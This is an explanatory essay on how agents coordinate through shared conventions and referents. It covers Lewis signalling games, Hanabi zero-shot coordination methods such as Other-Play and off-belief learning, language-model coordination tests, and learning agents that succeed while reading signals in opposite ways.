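# Shared words and shared referents: what agents need in order to coordinate

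## What does it take for two agents to mean the same thing?

To communicate, agents, whether people or computer programs, need two kinds of agreement. They need a common way of using signals, such as a vocabulary or a code, which philosophers and linguists call a convention. They also need those signals to pick out the same things in the world. The thing a word picks out on a given occasion is its referent. In everyday talk the two kinds of agreement usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

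Two agents can use the same words to refer to different things. Suppose Ana and Ben work in a warehouse with seven storage bays in a row. Both call the bays by number, but Ana counts from the loading door and Ben counts from the office at the opposite end. When Ana asks Ben to put a pallet of glass in bay 3, he takes it to the one she calls bay 5. Neither of them has misheard anything or used an unfamiliar word. If Ana asks for bay 4, the middle one, Ben takes the pallet to the right place and neither of them discovers the mismatch.

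Small changes to the story give four cases.

| | Same bay in mind | Different bays in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Same way of naming bays | Both say "bay 3" and count from the door. The pallet arrives. | Both say "bay 3" and count from opposite ends. The request sounds clear, and the pallet goes to the wrong bay. |
| Different ways of naming bays | Ana says "bay 3", and Ben knows that bay only as "Cedar". Ben cannot act until Ana points or explains. | Ana says "bay 3", and Ben uses tree names and thinks Ana means the building next door. Translating the name would still send Ben to the wrong place. |

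Ben will probably ask about a name he does not know, but he has no reason to ask about a familiar one, so the top right-hand case can go unnoticed until somebody looks for the glass.

One could fairly object that the direction of counting is part of the convention, so Ana and Ben never shared one. Suppose instead that both follow the rule "count from the main entrance", but Ben wrongly believes the main entrance is on the office side. They still end up at different bays, even though they follow the same rule, because they disagree about the building.

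### Convention

The standard account of convention comes from the American philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It starts from coordination problems, in which agents can fit their actions together in more than one way and each cares mainly that the actions fit. One of Lewis's examples is from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. One person then had to call back while the other waited. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller call back, and they kept to it for about a decade, until the cut-offs ended. The person who had received the call, or the older of the two, could have called back instead, but each resident kept to the habit because the others did.

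Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if the following holds whenever the situation arises, and if it is common knowledge in the group that it holds:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
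3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have served: everyone would prefer general conformity to it, provided that at least all but one conformed.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary, in that they could have been different. Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

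Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of this definition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak by convention, although they know of no alternative. Ruth Millikan gave rationality no essential role and defined a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent. Cailin O'Connor argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees. These objections matter for the study of simple learning programs, which may settle on a code without representing what their partners know. The discussion below therefore uses a looser definition, in which a convention is a stable, partly arbitrary way of using signals that members of a group follow because the others do. Researchers also call a temporary agreement between two particular partners an "ad hoc convention", but "conceptual pact"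 is the clearer name.

Even a convention in this loose sense needs some prior agreement about the world. Suppose Ana phoned Ben yesterday and rang back when the line dropped. Today Ben phones Ana, and the line drops again. Doing the same as yesterday could mean that Ana rings back, or that the original caller, now Ben, does. Lewis pointed out that any precedent allows innumerable analogies of this sort, and that precedents guide people only because people mostly notice the same ones. Robert Sugden later used this point to criticise theories in which agents learn conventions from each other's past behaviour, because these theories assume that the learners already extrapolate from the past in the same way. Two agents who sort situations differently may learn different rules from the same history.

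### The signalling game

Lewis applied this analysis to language through signalling problems. In his example, a sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs no lantern, one or two so that Paul Revere knows what to do.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the smallest signalling game. The world is in state 0 or state 1, with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 0 or act 1. Both earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Two pairs of strategies succeed every time, and game theorists call them signalling systems.

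| | Sender in state 0 | Sender in state 1 | Receiver on A | Receiver on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | sends A | sends B | does act 0 | does act 1 |
| The other system | sends B | sends A | does act 1 | does act 0 |

Nothing in the game favours either system. Each player has four fixed strategies, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs are perfect, and twelve earn one half on average because the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal. The remaining two earn nothing because the sender follows one system while the receiver follows the other. Ana and Ben would be in this position in a warehouse with two bays, where each has a flawless code but they would do better by tossing a coin to choose the bay.

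A sender who sends the same signal in both states is pooling, and the signal then carries no information about the state. The information a signal carries about a state is log₂ of the ratio of the state's probability given the signal to its probability beforehand. In a signalling system, hearing A raises the probability of the right state from ½ to 1, so the signal carries log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Under pooling, the probability stays at ½, so the signal carries log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0 bits.

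With three states, three signals and three acts, agents can also get stuck with a system that only partly works. Suppose the sender uses A for both state 0 and state 1, and uses B or C for state 2, while the receiver answers A with act 0 and answers both B and C with act 2. They succeed in two states out of three, and neither can improve on that alone. If the sender tries B in state 1, the receiver still does act 2. If the receiver switches to act 1 in response to A, they fail in state 0 instead of state 1. This is partial pooling, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* treats as an alternative outcome to the perfect systems.

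The players can develop a code without agreeing on one first. In the learning process that Freeborn describes, the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player draws at random from the relevant urn. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time. Early chance successes lead the pair towards one system, and the signals gain meaning without either player proposing it.

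The game does leave out the problem in the warehouse. Real agents have to divide up their surroundings on their own, but whoever writes down the game specifies the states and which act fits each one. Because the players never have to work out what there is to talk about, a signalling system settles the use of the signals and their referents at the same time.

### Referent, concept and world model

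Suppose Ana and Ben now agree to count from the loading door. They can still end up at different bays if their concepts of a bay differ. A concept is an agent's way of sorting things, and it determines what the agent applies a word to. If Ana counts the battery-charging alcove beside the door as a bay and Ben does not, Ana's third bay is Ben's second. In a building without an alcove, they would count the same bays, and nobody would find out that their concepts differed.

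Two agents can agree on which thing a word refers to and still have different world models. A world model is an agent's internal picture of what exists, where it is, what state it is in and how it behaves. Ana and Ben may agree on which bay is bay 3 while Ben believes that its floor can bear two tonnes and Ana knows that it cannot. They have the same referent, but Ben may still do something dangerous with the pallet.

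### Common ground

Two agents may also agree without knowing that they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If Betty had addressed one email to both, the visit would have been common ground between them.

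In the warehouse, this difference can lead to a misplaced pallet. Suppose the manager tells Ana and Ben, in two private conversations, that from today everybody counts bays from the loading door. Ana assumes that Ben has not heard. She wants the third bay from the door, so she asks for "bay 5", its number in Ben's old system. Ben has heard, so he walks to the fifth bay from the door. The glass ends up in the wrong place again, even though both of them know the new rule.

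*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) starts from common belief, which a group has when all its members believe something, all believe that all believe it, and so on. In the simplest case, a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief. She can be wrong about that, and if two speakers presuppose different things, at least one of them is wrong. Unlike common knowledge, the common ground can also be false. For example, it can be common ground between two people that Napoleon was Greek.

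Nobody can check an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts 30 propositions for two people even if the list stops after four levels, and 340 for four people. Clark finds a finite formulation, which goes back to Lewis, more plausible as a description of what people have in their heads. It relies on a shared basis, such as two friends' spoken agreement to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each friend has the information that they made the agreement, and the agreement indicates to each that the other has this information too and that they will meet at noon. Ana and Ben's two private conversations did not give them such a basis, but an announcement to both in the same room would have.

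Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) warn in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* that writers use "shared knowledge", "common knowledge" and "common ground" differently. Below, "common ground" means what partners both believe and think each other believes, so it excludes beliefs they merely happen to share.

### Two senses of "grounding"

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and the things in the world that it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, he asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own, instead of one borrowed from the people who interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words. He proposed tying symbols to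 non-symbolic representations, either analogues of how things look, sound or feel, or representations of the features that stay constant across a category.

Later papers link symbols to different things. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) relates symbols to concepts. *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) relates concrete nouns to representations in an internal world model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes five notions of grounding and argues that the most basic one anchors a representation in the world itself. Ana and Ben have both grounded "bay 3" by all three accounts. Each has a concept of a bay and a mental map of the row, and each uses "bay 3" for a real place, but they use it for different bays.

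Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" for the work that partners do together to establish that they have understood what one of them said (Clark and Brennan, 1991, *Grounding in Communication*). One partner presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In a recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's view, he had not managed to ask his question until she showed that she had understood it. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) notes that researchers in language technology usually use the word for a link from language to images, databases or earlier text, whereas cognitive scientists use it for the building of common ground. The full terms, symbol grounding and conversational grounding, distinguish the two senses.

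According to Clark and Brennan, people try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, rather than perfectly. A rough idea of where "down at the far end" is will do if Ana wants the floor swept there, but not if she wants a pallet of acid put there. If several bays would serve equally well, Ben can misunderstand which one Ana meant and still satisfy her.

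The criterion requires a belief, and that belief can be false. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it. In one of their examples, a person reads out part of a book's identification number, "F six two", and the listener repeats it. Repetition is enough there because the listener only has to get the characters right. When Ben repeats "bay 3", he shows that he heard the words, but Ana may believe he also understood which bay she meant. If he had asked "Third from the office?" instead, she could have corrected him.

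## Why do agents that know the same world still fail without shared conventions?

Ana and Ben can agree on every fact about the warehouse and still send a pallet to the wrong place because their codes differ. If both codes use the same few signals, neither of them will see an unfamiliar signal and realize that the codes don't match.

AI researchers have studied this situation mainly through Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5. Each player can see every hand except their own. The team tries to play the cards of each colour in ascending order. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in a partner's hand that has it. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrongly played card,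 and scores zero if it loses all three. Otherwise it scores a point for each correctly played card, up to 25.

The rules guarantee only the literal content of a hint. If Alice points out Bob's green cards, those cards are green. But hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more. For example, Alice and Bob may agree to give a colour hint only for a card that is safe to play, so "green" also means "play this". Many other codes would work as well.

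Programs usually learn the game through self-play, in which an agent plays many games with a copy of itself and shifts towards the choices that scored well. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with one such method, varying only the neural network's design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together. In one case, two agents had learned the same game from the same rules, but when one hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second.

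Hu and colleagues call the task of playing well with such a stranger zero-shot coordination. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but the agents cannot practise together or compare strategies.

### The lever game

Ana and a stranger face the same difficulty in a much smaller game from the same paper. Each pulls one of ten levers, without any contact with the other. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but the players earn nothing unless they pull the same lever. They have no shared names for the levers, so nothing distinguishes the nine from one another.

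Ana's expected payoff depends on how the stranger chooses.

| | Stranger pulls the 0.9 lever | Stranger pulls one of the nine at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pulls the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ana pulls one of the nine | 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |

Let q be the probability that the stranger pulls the 0.9 lever. Ana then expects 0.9q from that lever and (1 − q)/9 from any other. The 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above 1/9.1, or about 11%, so even a modest suspicion that the stranger has thought the problem through is enough reason for her to pull it.

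Self-play leads agents away from the lever worth 0.9. An agent that practises with its own copy can settle on any of the other nine levers and earn 1 every time, so it has no reason to accept less. When Hu and colleagues ran the game, self-play agents earned 1 in training and then failed with partners they had not trained with.

### Averaging over symmetries

Other-Play changes what the agent is trained to maximise. The two players' policies, π₁ and π₂, are their rules for choosing an action given what they have seen so far, and J is the expected score.

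- Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂).
- Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ in Φ.

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry relabels the states, observations and actions without changing the game's workings or rewards, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In effect, the agent practises with partners who follow the same strategy but have made every arbitrary choice differently.

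Suppose both players' policy is to pull lever 4, one of the nine levers that pay 1. Relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine equally often, so the average payoff is 1/9. Relabelling cannot move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same, so players who both pull it still earn 0.9. Agents trained with Other-Play chose that lever and earned 0.9 with both their training partners and strangers.

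In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 5! = 120 ways of relabelling the five colours (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). In each training game, each player sees the colours through its own random relabelling. A code in which red means "play your newest card" then fails, because the partner may see red as blue.

Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play at about 24. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task, unrelated to symmetry, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable. That task alone raised cross-play to 17.65, perhaps because it encouraged agents to act on facts about their cards. Combining the two raised it to 22.07.

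The averaging in Other-Play doesn't remove every private code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours doesn't change that code, because it treats all colours alike.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, under a scoring rule that let them keep their points after losing all three lives. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

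### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on a symmetry. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) sets out to train agents that begin with no conventions at all. It illustrates the method with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch a lamp on or leave it off without affecting the reward. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5 from the reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess from Bob earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5.

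As in the smallest signalling game, there are two perfect but opposite codes, and agents using either one earn 10 in self-play. Partners from separate training runs are about as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10, so they earn about zero on average.

An agent trained by off-belief learning reasons as though all past moves were random and all future moves will be sensible.

1. Bob sees the lamp on. A random Alice would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob still thinks each animal equally likely. A guess is worth 0 on average, and he takes the 0.5.
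2. If the barrier is gone, Bob sees the animal, whatever Alice's reason for removing it. He guesses correctly and gains 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to respond in these ways. A lamp signal would therefore earn 0.5, ending the game would earn 1, and removing the barrier would earn 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier.

More generally, let h be everything an agent has observed. The agent values its position as V(h) = E[V₁(w)], where w is a possible full history of the game, including what the agent cannot see, and V₁(w) is the expected score from there on if everyone plays the new policy. The agent weights each w by its probability given h, assuming everyone has played the old, random policy so far.

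Agents must keep their assumptions about past and future actions separate. In cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, the first-level agent assumes that its partner always acts at random. Alice therefore expects Bob to guess at random even when he can see the animal, so she gives up and takes the payoff of 1. With off-belief learning, she shows Bob the animal. This earns less than telling him by code would, but it doesn't require a shared code.

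The method can then add conventions one level at a time. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 agent, which tends to share useful facts and take good actions when it can. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. A level 3 agent interprets moves as those of a level 2 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has exactly one outcome given the level below, so agents trained separately should add the same conventions in the same order. In practice, small errors build up, and in the cat and dog game the higher levels began to differ between runs.

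The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi from the off-belief learning paper. The last column is for games with a program that Hu and colleagues trained on records of online games to imitate people.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
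| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

In Hanabi, level 1 agents play from the rules alone, without conventions. More than 60% of the cards they played were ones whose colour and rank they both knew, but they scored about three points less than agents with a good shared code. In the cat and dog game, Alice and Bob lose half their winnings without conventions. By level 4, the Hanabi agents have almost closed the gap, but they are using conventions again, although they did not have to meet to agree on them.

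The method has another drawback, which these scores do not measure. An agent that interprets every past move by a fixed assumption cannot learn a new code from its partner, whereas human players often work out a partner's habits during a game and adjust.

### Separating the task from the partner

An agent that will meet the same partner repeatedly could learn that partner's code instead of avoiding codes, and it should be able to do this without relearning the task. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) built a neural network for this purpose, with one module for the task and a separate module for each partner. With partner i in situation s, the probability of an action a is proportional to g(a | s) × pᵢ(a | z), where g comes from the task module, pᵢ comes from the partner's module, and z is a summary of the situation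 that the task module passes to the partner's module.

This design alone does not ensure that the task module learns the task and the partner modules learn habits. Shih and colleagues added a penalty that pulls g, the task module's distribution over actions, towards the agent's average behaviour across all its partners. If the rules leave only one good action, the agent takes it with every partner, and g concentrates on that action. When several actions would work, the agent's choice varies with the partner, so g spreads across those actions. With a new partner, the agent starts with the trained task module and a blank partner module. Networks with the penalty generally adapted best in a simple choice game, a block-placing task and a reduced Hanabi with a single colour, although most of the partners were programs.

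The paper also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. Twenty-three pairs of people in separate rooms tried to pick the same good option from a set of four. They had five tries at each of three situations and saw each other's choice after every try. On the first try, they did well when one option was good and worse when two were. They then moved on to three new situations. When two options were good, pairs coordinated much better on the first try if those same two had been the good options in an earlier situation than if the combination was new.

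When the game had one best answer, knowing the game was enough for these pairs to coordinate. When two answers were equally good, they also needed some shared history, which helped little once the options changed.

### Where scores stand now

Two-player Hanabi is close to solved for separately trained copies of the same kind of agent. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play but changed one setting, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. At a low value, two-player agents scored 24.51 in self-play but only 15.45 in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together. With four players, the cross-play score was 0.31. At a higher value, two-player agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, above the previous cross-play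 record of 24.30. Rewarding randomness more strongly stops an agent from committing early to one of several equivalent codes. After training, the agent takes whichever action it rates most probable.

This does not always work. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of the cat and dog game in which showing Bob the animal reduces the payoff by 8. Showing it would still earn 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 1 for ending the game. But Bob's guesses are partly random during training, so Alice cannot count on him to use what he sees, and she learns to end the game.

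Agents score lower with partners that follow human conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live, whose players follow a known collection of conventions. They trained programs to imitate the recorded moves, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The two-player stand-ins' top choice matched the human player's actual move 63% of the time. The table gives several agents' scores in two-player games with these stand-ins.

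| Partner of the stand-in | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Another stand-in | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to suit an imitator of people, from 1,858 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described in its prompt | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 |

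The best agent used no human data, yet it came within two points of a partner that had learned from the whole collection. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored more than four points higher when given a written description of the conventions, but it still scored zero in at least half its games. It had not trained on Hanabi and played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000. All these partners are programs that imitate one online community, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave games with real people to future work.

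*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi with two to five players and found that further training on Hanabi data brought a small open model up to the level of strong proprietary reasoning models.

Without such training, language models often invent a convention and act as if their partner shares it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models the cat and dog game and told them to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners. Removing the barrier would have guaranteed a score of 5, but most pairings of different models scored far less. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that neither code was better, then switched the lamp on for a cat because "on" seemed the usual match for the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Other models switched the lamp on no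 matter which animal they saw.

The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise always switched the lamp on. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had found the safe strategy in the original game when larger ones had not. Newer models show no steady improvement either. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the barrier much less often than GPT-5.2. In a small version of Hanabi, a common failure was that the receiver of a hint assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, while the giver had no such rule in mind.

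Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short written principles, which told them to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. With these, the models consistently removed the barrier. But in games where the partners had time to develop a code, the principles led the agents to keep to the safe option and never develop one.

### When the agents describe the game differently

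The case for Other-Play assumes that the designers face the same game and that its symmetries leave one best answer. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that the symmetries can leave more than one best answer even when the designers face the same game. In its example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other chose.

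In the first round, the players can only pick at random, which earns 0 on average. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they pick at random again. Both plans earn ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ on average, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they earn ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −½. Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a rule for choosing among the best policies, but pointed out that such a rule is itself an arbitrary agreement made in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without.

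Differences in how designers write their code seem to matter less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, with 11 competent versions of the training program. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, but every version worked from the same description of the game.

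Descriptions written in words bring in associations that symmetry arguments ignore, and these can help agents coordinate. Hayler and colleagues had language models write programs to play a miniature game with two incompatible codes and a safe option. The models independently paired A with 1 and C with 2, and their programs coordinated almost perfectly. An agent that ignored the labels would have taken the safe option and earned less. But in another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and a different one had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Even alphabetical order depends on the description, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

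Coordination can also fail when agents have different facts. Suppose the stranger's designer rounds the lever payoffs to whole numbers. The 0.9 lever stands out only if both players can see that it is different, but the stranger now sees ten levers that all pay 1 and picks one at random. If Ana sticks to the 0.9 lever, her expected payoff is 1/10 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 she could expect from any other lever.

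Other-Play also needs someone to supply the list of symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents learn the symmetries instead, including some that go beyond relabelling. However, Forkel and colleagues note that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the procedure may miss some.

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) dropped the requirement that players know the same game. Each agent sees its own distorted version of the game and learns to allow for the distortion by training on many such games. Agents trained this way coordinated well with new partners, but the method still assumes common knowledge of the range of possible games and of how the distortions arise. Ana would no longer need the same floor plan as Ben, but she would need to know what sort of mistakes his might contain, and he would need to know that she knew this.

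## Can agents coordinate perfectly while reading their signals differently?

In some games, two agents can read every signal in opposite ways and still earn the full reward every time. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a signalling game in which pairs of agents did this in about half of all runs. Such a mismatch is harder to notice than in Hanabi, where scores collapse when separately trained agents misread each other's hints.

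### A game played from two rooms

Suppose Ana's room has a light that is either red or green, and Ben's room has a switch that he can open or close. Ana sees the light and sends Ben a signal, and Ben sets the switch. Both then receive a reward of 1 if the switch position suits the colour and −1 if it does not. In other episodes they swap roles.

The sender never sees the switch, and the receiver never sees the light. Neither knows the reward rule, which may be "open on red, close on green" or the reverse. If the receiver knew the rule, he could infer from a reward for opening the switch that the light had been red. Without the rule, the two agents share only the signal and the reward. Kondylidis and colleagues chose this extreme case to represent partners who perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

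Each agent keeps one table of values for sending and another for receiving. Vₛ(c, s) is the total reward the agent has earned by sending signal c in state s. Vᵣ(c, a) is the total it has earned by doing act a on hearing c. After an episode with reward r:

- the sender changes Vₛ(c, s) to Vₛ(c, s) + r
- the receiver changes Vᵣ(c, a) to Vᵣ(c, a) + r

A sender considers only the signals that have earned a higher reward in the current state than in any other, and invents a new one if it has none. A receiver considers every act. Both choose at random, favouring options with higher values. If Ben has earned 1 by opening the switch on a ping and 0 by closing it, he opens it on the next ping with probability e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰), or about 73%. At first, the agents also explore 20% of the time by choosing among their options with equal probability, but they no longer do so from episode 5,000. They forget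 any signal they have not used in their last 20 episodes.

### Opposite codes, full reward

Suppose the true rule is "open on red, close on green". In the first episode, Ana sees red and sends a ping, Ben happens to open the switch, and both earn 1. Ana now favours sending a ping when she sees red, and Ben favours opening the switch when he receives one.

In the next episode, Ben is the sender, and he also sees red. He has learned what to do when he hears a ping, but without the reward rule he cannot tell which colour it goes with. He sends a buzz instead, Ana happens to open the switch, and both earn 1 again. If they carry on like this, they develop these habits.

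| | Sees red | Sees green | Hears a ping | Hears a buzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sends a ping | sends a buzz | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| Ben | sends a buzz | sends a ping | opens the switch | closes the switch |

All four exchanges succeed. When Ana sees red, she sends a ping and Ben opens the switch. When she sees green, she sends a buzz and he closes it. When Ben sees red, he sends a buzz and Ana opens the switch, and when he sees green, he sends a ping and she closes it. But if Ana heard her own ping, she would close the switch, which is the wrong act for red. Kondylidis and colleagues call exchanges like these successful misunderstandings, because the agents earn the reward even though the receiver does not do what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal.

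Neither agent has any reason to change. If Ana tries sending a buzz on red, Ben closes the switch and both lose 1.

The agents can also draw false conclusions from their success. Suppose each tries to work out the reward rule by assuming that the other reads signals as they do. Ana sends a ping on red and earns 1. She would have closed the switch on a ping, so she concludes that Ben closed it and that closing suits red. Ben sends a buzz on red and earns 1. He would have closed the switch on a buzz, so he also concludes that closing suits red. Both now believe the reverse of the true rule. If they compared notes, their agreement might make them more confident in this mistake.

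To detect such cases, Kondylidis and colleagues tracked the average reward along with three other measures:

- alignment, the degree to which agents interpret signals in the same way
- intent met, the share of episodes in which the receiver does what the sender would have done on the same signal
- successful misunderstandings, the share of episodes that earn the reward although the receiver does something else

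Ana and Ben score 1 for reward, 0 for alignment, 0 for intent met and 1 for successful misunderstandings.

The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes a similar measure, inter-agent divergence, which compares how two agents respond to the same message. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of each act by agents i and j after a message, and let M be their average. The divergence is ½[KL(Pᵢ‖M) + KL(Pⱼ‖M)], where KL(P‖M) is the average of log₂(P ÷ M) over the acts, weighted by P. On a ping, Ana always closes the switch and Ben always opens it, so M gives each act a probability of ½. Each KL term is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, so the divergence is 1 bit, the highest possible value. If they read the ping alike, the divergence would be 0. An experimenter can calculate the divergence by giving both agents the same message, but Ana and Ben never see each other's responses.

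### What happens when partners change

Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. In each run, the agents had 10,000 episodes to develop a code and another 10,000 in which they met new partners.

| First phase | Reward | Alignment | Intent met | Change in second phase | Reward 100 episodes later | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 | A third agent joins | 0.62 | 0.80 |
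| Three agents, all pairs interact | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, one pair never interacts | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | That pair may interact | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The alignment of 0.48 for two agents is an average over runs that mostly fell near the extremes. In about 40% of runs, the receiver nearly always responded to signals as the sender would have, and in about another 40% it almost never did. This split arises because, under the learning rule, an agent's sending table doesn't affect its receiving table. Ana's signals to Ben and Ben's signals to Ana are therefore two separate games. Each game settles on one of two codes, and the two games settle on the same code about half the time.

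Perfect coordination is no longer possible when a third agent, Cara, joins a pair with opposite codes. If she sends a ping on red, Ben opens the switch but Ana closes it. If she hears a ping, it could be Ana reporting red or Ben reporting green, and agents in this game act on the signal alone, regardless of who sent it. At best, Cara can coordinate with one partner when she sends and one when she receives.

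A rough calculation shows how much this should lower the average reward. Three agents can form six sender-receiver pairings. If Ana and Ben keep their old habits, four pairings succeed and two fail, for an average reward of (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. In the other half of the runs, Ana and Ben share a code, so the reward should return to about 1. The overall average would then be about 0.67. The actual average was 0.80, which suggests that some of the mismatched groups partly adapted. They may have done so by using extra signals, since agents used 2.75 signals on average when two would have been enough.

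When all three agents interacted from the beginning, they learned more slowly at first. Their average reward was 0.36 after 100 episodes, compared with 0.60 for two agents. But they ended with nearly identical codes, and a fourth agent could learn their shared code.

In the third experiment, Ana and Cara at first each interact with Ben but not with each other. Suppose Ben has the habits in the table above, and Ana and Cara both have the habits it lists for Ana. Each coordinates well with Ben. But when Ana sends Cara a ping on red, Cara closes the switch, as Ana would have done, and both lose 1 because their habits are the same. This is why the share of episodes in which intent was met rose from 0.50 to 0.69 in the second phase while the reward fell from 0.99 to 0.71.

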